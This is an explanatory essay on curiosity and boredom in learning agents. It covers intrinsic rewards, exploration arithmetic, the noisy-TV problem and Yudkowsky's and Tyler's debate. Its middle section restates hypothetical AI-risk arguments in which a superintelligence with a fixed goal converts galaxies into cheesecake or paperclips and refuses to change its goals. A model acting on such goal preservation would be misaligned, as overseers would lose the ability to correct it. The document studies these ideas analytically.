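# Open-ended curiosity in programs, and why searching random programs rarely finds interesting behaviour

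## What the question asks, and the basic ideas

Open-ended curiosity is the tendency to keep looking for new things worth learning, with no final goal that would end the search. A scientist who has understood a problem, for example, usually looks for another. Most programs that learn or plan lack this tendency. A program that aims only for a high score in a video game will play the highest-scoring level forever once it has found it.

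Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, makes the same point with a maze. Someone who has found the way out has little reason to stand at the exit reliving it, or to walk the same route again. A program that maximises value would do both, provided the exit gives reward and the game continues. Gershman attributes the difference to where goals come from, since engineers give the program its goal while people keep making up new ones. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, similarly divide scientific work into answering given questions and coming up with good ones.

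This raises two questions. The first is whether anyone can write a program that behaves like the scientist, and what signal would drive that behaviour. The second is why we shouldn't just run programs at random until one of them does something interesting. This second question matters most if the first has no good answer. Everything a computer does, it does by running some program, so if a program with the scientist's habits is possible, it is somewhere on the list of all possible programs.

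### Agents and rewards

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a controller that adjusts a furnace. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reward here is a number the agent receives after each action, and does not imply pleasure.

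The usual mathematical setting, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a survey, has five parts. There is a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the chance of each next state after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy is the agent's way of choosing actions. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

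r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on.

A little arithmetic shows why such an agent stays at the exit of the maze. Suppose each step spent at the exit gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Staying put is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If the agent steps into an unfamiliar corridor and comes straight back, it misses one reward, worth 0.9, and the total falls to 9.1. Unless the agent has reason to expect a better reward in the corridor, nothing makes up for that loss. This is fixed optimisation, which uses one unchanging measure of success and places no value on variety or learning for their own sake.

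In reinforcement learning, somebody has to choose the reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described the usual practice as tailoring the reward to a single problem, for example by giving 1 for a win at backgammon and 0 for a loss. They wanted a motivational system that engineers would not have to rebuild for each new task.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

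An extrinsic reward, such as a win at backgammon or a game score, measures success at an outside task. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) defines it as a reward from a static function that does not depend on the agent's past experience, so the thousandth identical win gives the same reward as the first.

An intrinsic reward depends on the agent's own learning or experience, so the same event can earn a large reward at first and none later. In a simple example by Chentanez and colleagues, an agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. Whenever the light or sound changed, the agent received a reward proportional to its error in predicting the change. The first time the light came on, the reward was large, and the agent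 tried to make the light come on again. With practice its predictions improved, the reward shrank, and the agent got "bored" (the researchers' quotation marks) and moved on to something else. However, the researchers had decided in advance to reward only changes in light and sound.

Prediction error is only one candidate for the signal. Another is learning progress, the rate at which predictions improve. Engineers often mix an intrinsic reward with an extrinsic one by taking a weighted sum, which Yu and colleagues write as

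r = λ·r_int + (1 − λ)·r_ext

with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent cares only about the task. At λ = 1 it has no task, and everything depends on what the intrinsic term pays for.

*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation by why an agent acts. Aubret and colleagues give the example of two students doing the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade. "Intrinsic" here doesn't mean that the reward comes from inside the agent, since in an animal every reward signal does, including the one set off by a pat on the head. The distinction may not be sharp, however. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis consider reward signals from an evolutionary perspective and conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, with no hard and fast feature separating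 them.

An intrinsic reward is different from what philosophers call intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake", as pleasure or knowledge might, and the term is traditionally used in a moral sense. An intrinsic reward is a number in a program, which can reward something whether or not it is good.

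### Exploring, and wanting to explore

Even an agent with a fixed goal has some reason to try new things, because at the start it does not know what works. Suppose it has pulled lever A fifty times for an average of 5 points, and lever B once for 3 points. Exploitation means pulling A again, because it is the best option known so far. Exploration means trying B again, because one pull of a partly random lever is weak evidence and B might average 8. If B really averages 3, the agent loses about 2 points each time it pulls B instead of A. If B averages 8, the agent could gain 3 points on every later pull by switching. An agent needs to both explore and exploit to do well.

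The simplest way to explore is to act at random a small fraction of the time. This works where rewards come often, but fails in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Aubret and colleagues use as their standard example of scarce reward. The player has to get through rooms full of obstacles, and scores only on finding an object or reaching an exit. An agent exploring at random almost never completes the long sequence of moves that leads to a first reward, so it has nothing to learn from. Intrinsic rewards can help by rewarding the agent for getting somewhere unfamiliar, even before it has scored any points. However, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) point out in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that the behaviour that maximises intrinsic rewards need not yield the most informative experience available.

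All of this treats exploration as an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps the agent get something else, rather than a terminal goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives opening a car door as an example of an instrumental goal, since few people enjoy it for its own sake, and eating chocolate as an example of a terminal one.

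*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a numerical example. Your sister has pneumonia, and you assign a utility of 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which is 0.9 for giving her penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it, so you give it. Penicillin has no utility of its own, and all of its value comes from your beliefs about what it does. If you came to believe that it causes pneumonia, you would fight to keep it away from her, but you would still assign a utility of 1 to her living.

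The same test works for curiosity, if curiosity means choosing actions because of what one expects to learn from them. If the knowledge had no use, an agent with instrumental curiosity would stop looking, because it wanted the knowledge only for points or profit, while an agent with terminal curiosity would carry on. Boredom, the loss of interest in whatever no longer teaches anything, divides in the same way. An agent may drop a stale activity because a more rewarding one is available, or because it treats staleness itself as bad.

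The agent's goals are easy to confuse with its designer's. When λ is 1 in the weighted sum above, the agent pursues only learning, so curiosity is a terminal goal for the agent. The engineer who set λ may value that curiosity only as a way to get a robot that picks up useful skills.

### Programs as strings of bits

The search question needs different ideas, starting with what it means to pick a program at random. A computer stores every program as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. There are two strings of one bit. Adding another bit doubles the number, because each existing string can continue with a 0 or a 1, so there are four strings of two bits, eight of three, and 2ⁿ of n bits. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits and more than 10³⁰ of a hundred bits, which is about the length of a dozen typed characters.

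Chaitin, in *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, picks a random program by flipping a coin each time the computer needs another bit. The computer itself detects when the program is complete and stops reading bits. Any particular N-bit program then has probability 1/2ᴺ. A given 10-bit program appears about once in a thousand tries and a given 20-bit program about once in a million, so this method heavily favours short programs.

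Some programs eventually stop, or halt, while others run forever. Watching a program run can show that it halts, but can't show that it never will, because it might stop just after we give up. For example, suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. Watching it for centuries wouldn't have told us whether it would ever halt. We know that it never halts only because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

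The halting problem is to find one general procedure that decides, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. Chaitin's version of the proof starts by assuming that there is one, H. We can then write a program P that contains H and its own length, N bits. P goes through every program of up to 100N bits, uses H to throw out the ones that never halt, runs the others to the end and collects the numbers they print. Then P prints the smallest positive whole number missing from the collection, and halts. No program of up to 100N bits can print that number and halt, but P does, and it is only N bits long. This contradiction means that H cannot exist.

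The halting problem matters even though the search is for programs that never run out of new things to do. Suppose we take any program that prints no stars and alter it to print one just before it halts. The altered program prints a star exactly when the original halts, so anyone with a general way to tell whether a program will ever print a star could solve the halting problem. A searcher who has watched a dull program for an hour therefore has no general method for deciding whether it will stay dull.

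The last idea is a measure of how much pattern an output contains. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, however slowly that program runs. The Python line `print("0" * 1000000)` prints a million zeros and has only 20 characters, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. For a record of a million coin flips, almost certainly no program is much shorter than one that contains the entire record and prints it, which takes about a million bits. This is because fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs are more than 20 bits shorter than an n-bit string, and each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in a million has a program that short. Chaitin calls a string irreducible when no program shorter than the string itself produces it.

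The choice of programming language changes these figures by no more than a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. A bigger problem is that nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, and some of those will still be running with no sign of whether they will ever print anything. Finding a short program proves that the complexity is no higher than that program's length, and usually nobody can prove more than that.

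Neither string is interesting. The zeros have almost the lowest complexity a string of that length can have and the coin flips almost the highest, so an output doesn't become more interesting simply by being more or less complex. Researchers have proposed several rival definitions of interestingness.

### Why both questions need a test

The design question and the search question face the same obstacle, which is that there is no agreed test for "interesting". Training an agent is a search through possible policies, and the reward is the test that scores each policy along the way. Someone who runs random programs may not need a test to guide the search, but still needs one to know when to stop. For backgammon, the test is easy to write because the rules determine who won.

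A person also cannot look through all the results and pick out the good ones. Thirty bits is less than four typed characters, but there are about a billion strings of that length. Someone who spent one second on each, without sleeping, would need 34 years. Any worthwhile search must therefore judge results automatically, which requires somebody to write down first what counts as interesting. Doing so is a large part of answering the design question.

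Amayuelas and colleagues ask about agents built on language models, "Would we recognize a curious system if we saw one?" One of their proposed checks is to offer an agent several actions that are about equally good for its task, and test whether it prefers the most informative one and whether that preference disappears when the experimenters switch off the intrinsic signal. This check suits a system whose builders know where the signal is. A program generated by coin flips has no labelled parts and often no task, and the searcher may have only its output as evidence.

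## Boredom as a goal and exploration as a means

Even an agent with a fixed goal needs to explore, and to drop whatever no longer helps. This is some reason to expect every capable program to become curious by itself, in which case nobody would need to design a curious one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and its risks, argued in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that this need would not produce anything like human boredom. He agreed that such an agent would explore, but thought it would eventually stop and repeat the best thing it had found.

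### Yudkowsky's argument

His first premise is that people want a steady supply of new things to learn, even if learning them brings no other benefit. He explains this by evolution. Ancestors who tired of repetition tried new things, some of which turned out to be useful, so the tendency to get bored spread. People still have this tendency even where it does them no good, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

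The next premise is that an efficient optimiser, an agent that pursues one fixed goal without waste, explores only while it expects exploring to serve that goal better than the best method it already has. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Early on, it puts a lot of its resources into finding better ways to gather material and make clips. He also assumes that each improvement leaves less to gain from the next, so the machine gradually does less research and makes more clips. It ends up repeating one method, because nothing in its goal counts against repetition. Aliens without our kind of boredom might likewise spend the rest of time playing the most exciting level of the most exciting video game they had ever found.

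Human boredom doesn't apply to everything, and Yudkowsky thought that it shouldn't. People don't get bored of breathing the same way for decades, or of the laws of physics staying the same. Yudkowsky exempts things that are too simple to vary much, such as breathing, provided that other activities depend on them. He also exempts things general enough to allow endless variety, such as thinking. A physicist who got bored with changing her beliefs to fit the evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, would be making a mistake. Novelty matters between these two extremes, where a trivial change, such as a slightly different shade of pixel in an old video game level, doesn't count as new.

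Those levels are hard to locate exactly. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that finds every game different, until it gains access to its own code and sees the same routine evaluating positions and sorting moves each time. Both descriptions are accurate. Commenters on the essay proposed a simpler rule, which exempts from boredom anything that works towards a goal. Players of *Super Mario Bros.* don't tire of the jump button as long as jumping helps them advance. But this rule would also exempt the paperclip machine, since every clip works towards its goal. The rule explains why people put up with repetition in pursuit of a goal, but not why they would ever tire of the goal itself.

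### Replacing the emotion with a calculation

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in the online resources for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of these, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, argues that agents with very different goals would not all end up with human-like curiosity. It partly answers people who hope that an advanced AI would value novelty and therefore treat humanity well.

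*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an agent could investigate things without enjoying it, so the argument for convergence relies on a false dilemma when it assumes that an agent either enjoys finding things out or never investigates anything. The agent could calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to achieve its own goal if it first learns something.

An agent could learn from past cases which kinds of oddity tend to be worth investigating, and adopt a policy based on them. Such a policy could cover even discoveries that seem too unexpected for any calculation, such as finding treasure by digging up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity. The agent might always investigate a squawking noise in the bathroom, but look into discoloured ground only when doing so takes little effort. Human curiosity works rather like such a policy, but it probably isn't the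 best one, since it evolved long before modern science. For example, students often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than a story about Thor.

An agent that already calculates in this way has little use for the emotion. You open car doors to get into cars, and you wouldn't want a drug that made opening them delightful. It might even leave you opening and closing the door without driving anywhere.

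The prospect of enjoyment wouldn't persuade the agent either. Suppose an AI wants only to make as many titanium cubes as possible. It may correctly predict that if it rewrote itself to enjoy discovery, it would be glad of the change afterwards. But it decides using its present goal, and enjoying discovery would use resources that could have gone to making cubes, so it declines. *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from the same online resources, adds that if an AI did get bored, it would be bored by different things than people are.

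The contrast between emotion and calculation is less sharp than this suggests, because the calculation is hard. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, write the full value of an action as

Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a)

where Q is the total reward the agent expects from taking action a in state s, given what it knows now, and VOI is the extra value of what it would learn. Nobody can work out VOI exactly except in special cases, so programs approximate it. A common formula for choosing among levers, called the upper confidence bound, sets it to √(2 ln n / nᵢ), where n is the number of pulls so far and nᵢ is the number of pulls of lever i.

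In the earlier example, lever A averaged 5 points over fifty pulls and lever B gave 3 points on its only pull. If we rescale the points so that 10 becomes 1 and add the bonus for unfamiliar options, A scores 0.5 + 0.40 and B scores 0.3 + 2.80, so the agent pulls B. The bonus is only a means of earning points, though it looks a lot like curiosity to an onlooker, and an agent that found a better way of earning them would have no reason to keep it.

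### When exploring stops paying

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* illustrates the switch from exploring to repeating with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It can't work out the tastiest recipe in advance, so it has to try them. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years turning one of them into every plausible kind of cheesecake, never making the same one twice. Once it expected only negligible improvements from trying more recipes, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. The example assumes that a recipe's tastiness stays the same after the AI has learned it, and that the AI doesn't mind repetition.

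A smaller example shows where the switch happens. Suppose an agent's best known option gives a reward of m per use. The agent can also try a new option, whose fixed reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and one trial reveals that reward. The agent has T uses left, and its goal is to maximise its total reward.

If m is above 0.5, a trial costs something now, because the new option pays 0.5 on average. The expected loss is m − 0.5. The benefit comes later. The new option has a probability of 1 − m of being better than the old one, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − m)/2 on average. Multiplying these gives an expected gain of (1 − m)²/2 on each of the remaining T − 1 uses. A trial therefore pays if

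(T − 1)(1 − m)²/2 > m − 0.5

At m = 0.6, the loss is 0.1 and the gain is 0.08 per later use. Two later uses are enough to cover the loss, so the agent should try something new if it has three uses left. At m = 0.95, the loss is 0.45 and the gain is 0.00125 per later use, so the agent should try something new only if it has more than 361 uses left. With a million uses left, it stops exploring when m reaches about 0.999.

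The agent then never has a reason to start exploring again. While it repeats its best option, m stays the same and T only falls, so if a trial isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later. This is true even if the agent has an endless supply of untried options.

With a million uses, the agent needs about a thousand trials on average, because only one new option in a thousand gives a reward above 0.999. It then repeats a single option about 999,000 times. The number of trials grows roughly as the square root of T, so an agent with more time explores more in total but for a smaller share of its time, about one use in a hundred when T is ten thousand and one in a thousand when T is a million. Discounting future rewards shortens the search further. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9, like the one at the exit of the maze, would stop exploring at about m = 0.76 even if it lived forever.

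Agrawal and colleagues likewise base the value of information on how much the agent gains from better choices and how often it will get to use the information. Their model reproduces the experimental result that people explored more in games with more turns. Yudkowsky had wondered whether people get less easily bored as they age because they have less time left to use what they discover. The formula would predict the same of an efficient agent.

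### What would keep an agent exploring

Tim Tyler, who debated the point with Yudkowsky online, replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning it helps with almost any goal. An agent that keeps looking in the same place searches badly, so every efficient searcher avoids repeating itself, and human boredom approximates this. A gold-mining agent would tire of research that made no profit, though not of digging holes. In Tyler's view, the paperclip machine stops exploring only because it has exhausted its search space, which isn't true of efficient agents in general. He also thought the exploring would last a very long time, since learning how to spread through a galaxy takes very large experiments.

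Tyler and Yudkowsky both expect an efficient agent to explore while there is something to gain and then stop. They disagree about how long that takes. The worked example favours Yudkowsky on one point, because its agent stops exploring even though it always has untried options. It stops when no remaining improvement is worth the effort of finding. But this result depends on the example's assumptions about payoffs and the world.

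One assumption is that no payoff can exceed 1. If payoffs instead follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, higher payoffs are always possible but increasingly rare. A trial then gives up m − 1 on average and adds an average of e⁻ᵐ to each later use. With a million uses left, the agent keeps exploring until it finds a payoff of about 11.5, so it still stops, but after roughly 80,000 trials instead of a thousand. An agent would spend most of its life exploring only if huge payoffs were more common than this, or if each discovery made still better options available, as often happens in science and engineering.

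The other assumption is that the world is stable, so what the agent has learned remains true. Agrawal and colleagues consider a choice between one option that always gives a reward of 1 and another whose reward starts at 0 and then goes up or down by 1 at every step, with equal probability. While the agent keeps choosing the steady option, its best guess about the changing one remains 0, but the guess becomes less reliable. After four steps, the changing option has a 5 in 16 chance of giving more than 1. After a hundred steps, the chance is 46%. Eventually, trying the changing option is worth the expected loss. If it turns out to be better, the agent switches to it, and if not, the agent returns to the steady option and its uncertainty about the changing one starts growing again.

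An agent in a changing world may therefore never stop exploring, but it might not find much that is new. In another of their simulations, an agent runs a maze with two end points, and the rewards at the ends get shuffled every five trials. The agent has to keep checking the end it hasn't visited lately, but it never looks for a third place. Change alone gives an agent a reason to recheck old options. For it to keep looking for new kinds of thing, there must also always be better ones to find, and whether our world has them probably depends on the agent's goal. There may be a physical limit to how many paperclips an agent can make from a ton of steel. It could keep proving new theorems without limit, but if its goal were to make paperclips, it would want only the theorems that helped it make more of them.

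### Boredom in people

Yudkowsky's first premise is a claim about human psychology. Many psychologists treat boredom as a signal to change what one is doing. Agrawal and colleagues propose that it signals the opportunity cost of not exploring, which is the value a person gives up by staying with the current task. As someone masters a task, they have less left to learn from it, so the alternatives become more attractive. A task with purely random results is also boring, because there is nothing to learn from it.

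*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* (Geana and colleagues, 2016) describes three experiments that tested this idea. In the first, players predicted the next number in a series between 0 and 100. In one version, the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could learn to guess better. In a second version, all numbers were equally likely. In a third version, the experimenters told players each number before they answered. Players reported more boredom when their prediction errors were changing less, which suggests that they were bored when they weren't learning.

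In the second experiment, players could switch between versions. They spent the most time on the one they could learn from, even though the version that revealed the answers paid best. In the third, players chose between two uncertain levers, knowing which task would come next. Those who expected a more interesting task rated the levers more boring, and the more bored players explored the levers more, even though they couldn't leave early for the other task.

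These results give Yudkowsky's premise some support. The players gave up money to learn about a series of numbers they would probably never need again, as one would expect if they valued learning for its own sake. Geana and colleagues suggest that information-seeking may have acquired its own value through evolution or development. But it is hard to tell from short laboratory games whether people have a terminal desire to learn or are applying a useful habit where it happens not to help.

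Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, review the evidence and doubt that either novelty or opportunity cost fully explains boredom. In one study, people sat with nothing but their thoughts, either in an empty room or in a room with things to do that they weren't allowed to touch, such as a half-finished Lego puzzle. People in the second room were more bored, as the opportunity-cost account predicts.

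In other studies, bored people gave themselves electric shocks, and did so more often than sad people. In one of these, they had already felt the shock and said they would pay to avoid another, so they can't have been looking only for a new experience. People can also find meaning in regular family meals, which aren't novel, and be bored by experimental art that is new to them. Fatigue also signals opportunity costs, but it is a different feeling from boredom.

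Danckert and Elpidorou propose that boredom signals a gap between how engaged people are and how engaged they want to be. They also ask whether engineers should build robots that can get bored, and suggest that such robots would work less efficiently but learn more independently. If that is right, boredom would not help an agent whose only goal is to do a known task efficiently.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that people value novelty as much as Yudkowsky claimed. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he pointed out that plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they get money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car every year, it is often to signal status rather than to learn anything.

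Others replied that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, and that even these people don't watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. One commenter brought up people who happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times, and another suggested that they may be noticing new details each time, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. A third objected that if watching the same film again counts as novelty, the word has lost its ordinary meaning. This is a good objection, because no example could count against the premise if every repetition that people enjoy counts as new. Most people probably want some novelty for its own sake, but the amount varies a lot from person to person.

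### Replies since the 2025 book

John David Pressman's *Varieties of Doom* (2025) answers Yudkowsky's earlier writing on boredom and human values with a practical reason to expect AI agents to get bored. Programs that generate text one word at a time tend to fall into loops, because each repetition makes another more likely. An agent built on such a program can't do much unless something breaks the loop. Pressman thinks boredom may be loop prevention over several timescales, or a drive to explore more when learning slows down. He guesses there is a 90% chance that AI successors would have a form of boredom that people would find valuable.

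A commenter replied that a paperclip maximiser with loop prevention is still a paperclip maximiser. Loop prevention keeps an agent from getting stuck while it pursues its goal, but doesn't change the goal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* also allows that language models may come to want some useful habits for their own sake, as people did, but predicts that many AIs with a built-in drive to explore would replace it with a more efficient calculation when they got the chance.

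*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) is a less direct reply. It accepts that intelligence doesn't imply human morality, and that very strange minds are possible. But it denies that we should expect an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving itself to stay bound to some simple goal that emerged during its training. If so, the cheesecake eater might not keep its goal, but it wouldn't necessarily come to like novelty instead.

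A preference for variety can also be written into an agent's goal. Pressman argues that classical utility theory can't represent preferences such as missing summer in winter and winter in summer. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* had suggested getting round this by assigning utility to whole histories ("strawberries on Tuesday, blueberries on Wednesday") instead of to single meals.

For example, suppose strawberries are worth 10 and blueberries 8, but any fruit is worth only half as much if the agent ate it the day before. Eating strawberries every day yields 5 a day after the first day, while alternating yields an average of 9. The agent therefore alternates between the same two fruits forever, which avoids the penalty without teaching it anything new.

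## Curiosity written as a reward

Instead of rewarding variety, as the fruit eater's goal does, engineers can reward learning itself. This makes curiosity a terminal goal for the agent.

Many of the designs come from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010) reviews twenty years of them, and they all run roughly the same loop. A model predicts what the agent will observe, and a learning algorithm improves the model after new observations. A formula turns the model's errors or improvements into an intrinsic reward, and a reinforcement learner chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

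This loop lets an agent look for things it has never seen. Schmidhuber imagines an environment full of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds white noise. The model improves whenever the agent opens a red box, so the reinforcement learner needs only the simple rule of opening the next unopened red box.

The designs differ mainly in the formula. Four common ones reward prediction error, learning progress, expected information gain and compression progress.

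### Rewarding errors or improvements

Schmidhuber's 1990 design made the reward proportional to the model's prediction error, e:

r = e

One neural network predicted the agent's sensory inputs, and another used those predictions to choose actions. The design assumed that the model would improve wherever its errors were large. This is true in places like the simulated playroom, where the agent could learn to predict the light, but not where the errors never shrink because the data are random or the pattern is too hard for the model. This is called the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for surprise can end up watching television static forever because it can never predict the next picture.

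His 1991 designs rewarded learning progress instead:

r = e(before learning) − e(after learning)

Suppose an agent can watch a constant signal, flips of a fair coin, or a pattern that its model can learn. If the model gave probability p to what happened, its error is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 when p = 1 and 1 when p = 1/2. The table gives the average error per symbol over five successive blocks of data.

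| Block | Constant signal | Fair coin | Learnable pattern | Learning progress on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

If the reward is prediction error, the agent gets 1.0 per block for watching the coin, or 5.0 in total, and a total of 2.1 for watching the pattern, so it will watch the coin forever. If the reward is learning progress, it gets nothing for the coin or the constant signal, and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0 for the pattern. When the reward for the pattern reaches 0, the agent leaves to find something it can still learn, without needing a separate rule for boredom.

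The agent still has to explore. The coin and the pattern look equally unpredictable in the first block, so the agent has to spend time on both to find out which one it can learn. It also has to notice when the reward runs out. Schmidhuber points out that traditional reinforcement learning methods are not guaranteed to handle such vanishing rewards optimally.

The constant signal is a problem for a different proposal, by Karl Friston and colleagues, in which agents act to make their observations more predictable. They acknowledged the objection that such an agent should go into a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber replies that his agents would get bored there, because their reward would be zero once they could predict the darkness and their errors stopped falling.

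### Telling progress from luck

Real measurements are noisier than those in the table. Suppose a slow learner improves by 0.001 bits per block, while the measured error of each block varies by chance by about 0.05 bits. The difference between two neighbouring blocks then varies by about 0.07 bits, seventy times the true progress, so the agent can't tell the pattern from coin flips. Over 200 blocks, the improvement adds up to 0.2 bits and stands out from the noise, but an agent that leaves early won't detect it.

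Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues, who worked on curious robots, raised a related problem with Schmidhuber's earlier formula, which compares the error just before and just after a single experience. Chance can distort this comparison, and they thought it would work only for machines that learn slowly. A machine that memorises every situation at first sight would appear to make great progress even on coin flips. Their own method, intelligent adaptive curiosity, divides the robot's possible situations into regions and sends the robot where it predicts fast progress.

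Schmidhuber replies that the 1991 designs already dealt with chance. In one of them, an extra network learned to predict how the model would change. Random data push the model back and forth, so the changes cancel out and the extra network learns to predict no change. His more general solution is to test the old and new versions of the model on the agent's entire history. Because both versions are tested on the same data, luck affects both scores and the difference mostly reflects learning. But this test takes longer as the history grows, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that his working systems checked only parts of the history.

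He also objects that intelligent adaptive curiosity looks only one step ahead, so it chooses a small reward now over many huge ones later. This is a serious limitation for slow learners, because they may have the most to learn from the subjects that take them longest to understand.

### The video-game experiments

Prediction error became popular again as a reward in the late 2010s, when researchers trained agents to explore video games without using the score. The intrinsic curiosity module (Pathak and colleagues, 2017) and random network distillation (Burda and colleagues, 2018) became the two standard designs.

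The intrinsic curiosity module's reward is its error in predicting features of the next screen, rather than the raw screen. These features come from a network trained to guess, from two successive screens, which action the agent took between them. The network has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, but it can ignore things like leaves moving in the background. The agent can still be rewarded for randomness that its own actions cause, such as when it presses a button that switches a television to a random channel.

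Random network distillation rewards unfamiliar screens. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers. The prediction error serves as the reward. It is small for screens like those the second network has often trained on, and large for new ones. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the prediction target contains no randomness. However, a television showing static keeps producing new screens, so watching it can keep earning reward.

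*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested how noise affects these rewards, using grid puzzles instead of a video game. At each step, a program chose training data for a model from 32 sources, 24 of which generated learnable puzzles and 8 of which generated pure noise. When the program chose at random, 25% of the training was on noise. Rewarding prediction error raised this to 50%, random network distillation left it at 25%, and the intrinsic curiosity module reduced it to 18%.

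But avoiding noise wasn't enough to learn well, and all three kinds of curiosity did worse than random choices. After 5,000 training steps, the model trained on random choices had an accuracy of 37.6% on the active cells of test puzzles, averaged over 20 runs, compared with 37.1% for random network distillation, 34.7% for the intrinsic curiosity module and 33.8% for prediction error. The result might not carry over to games, where random choices rarely get an agent to new places.

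Researchers still use both designs as standard comparisons in 2026. Newer methods, including the one Mittal and Gupta propose, reward improvement instead of error. Other researchers have given curiosity bonuses to language models.

### Rewarding information

Schmidhuber's review also describes a 1995 design that rewards information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's probabilities. An agent with a list of hypotheses h can work out the expected gain before it acts. For each possible observation o, it compares its probabilities before and after seeing o, and then averages over the observations:

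expected gain = Σₒ P(o) · Σₕ P(h | o) · log₂[P(h | o) / P(h)]

Suppose an agent knows that a coin is either fair or has two heads, and thinks these are equally likely. The next flip has a 3/4 chance of landing heads, which would raise the probability of two heads from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of about 0.08 bits of information. It has a 1/4 chance of landing tails, which would prove the coin is fair, a gain of 1 bit. The expected gain is therefore about 0.31 bits. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent can learn nothing more about it from further flips, although each flip is still unpredictable.

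Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied idealised agents whose only goal is knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) discusses two kinds. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it can't predict, while an information-seeking agent maximises the expected gain in the formula above. In the coin example, the entropy-seeking agent values the first flip at 0.81 bits, which is the 0.31 bits of information plus 0.5 bits for the coin's possible randomness. After the coin has landed tails, the entropy-seeking agent values every further flip at 1 bit, while the information-seeking agent values each at 0. Only the entropy-seeking agent therefore has the noisy-TV problem.

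In a deterministic world, where nothing happens by chance, the two agents have the same goal, because an observation can be unpredictable only if the agent is missing some knowledge. If a program could compute that world, the gap between each agent's performance and the best possible is guaranteed to shrink towards zero. In some technical settings, however, one version of the entropy-seeking agent can fail to seek knowledge even when a single action would tell two possible worlds apart.

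*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against exploitation, because exploring is their only goal. They therefore also learn what would happen if they acted differently, which an agent whose only goal is points may never learn.

Nobody can build these agents exactly, because they average over infinitely many possible worlds. An agent with a finite list of worlds would eventually run out of things to learn. The total information it can expect to gain is at most its initial uncertainty, which is 1 bit in the coin example and 10 bits for 1,024 equally likely worlds.

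### Rewarding shorter descriptions

Information gain depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. Schmidhuber's example is the digits of π, which look random to a simple statistical learner, although a short program can compute them. That learner would stop earning a curiosity reward from π, just as it would from coin flips. An agent that searched for programs might discover the pattern.

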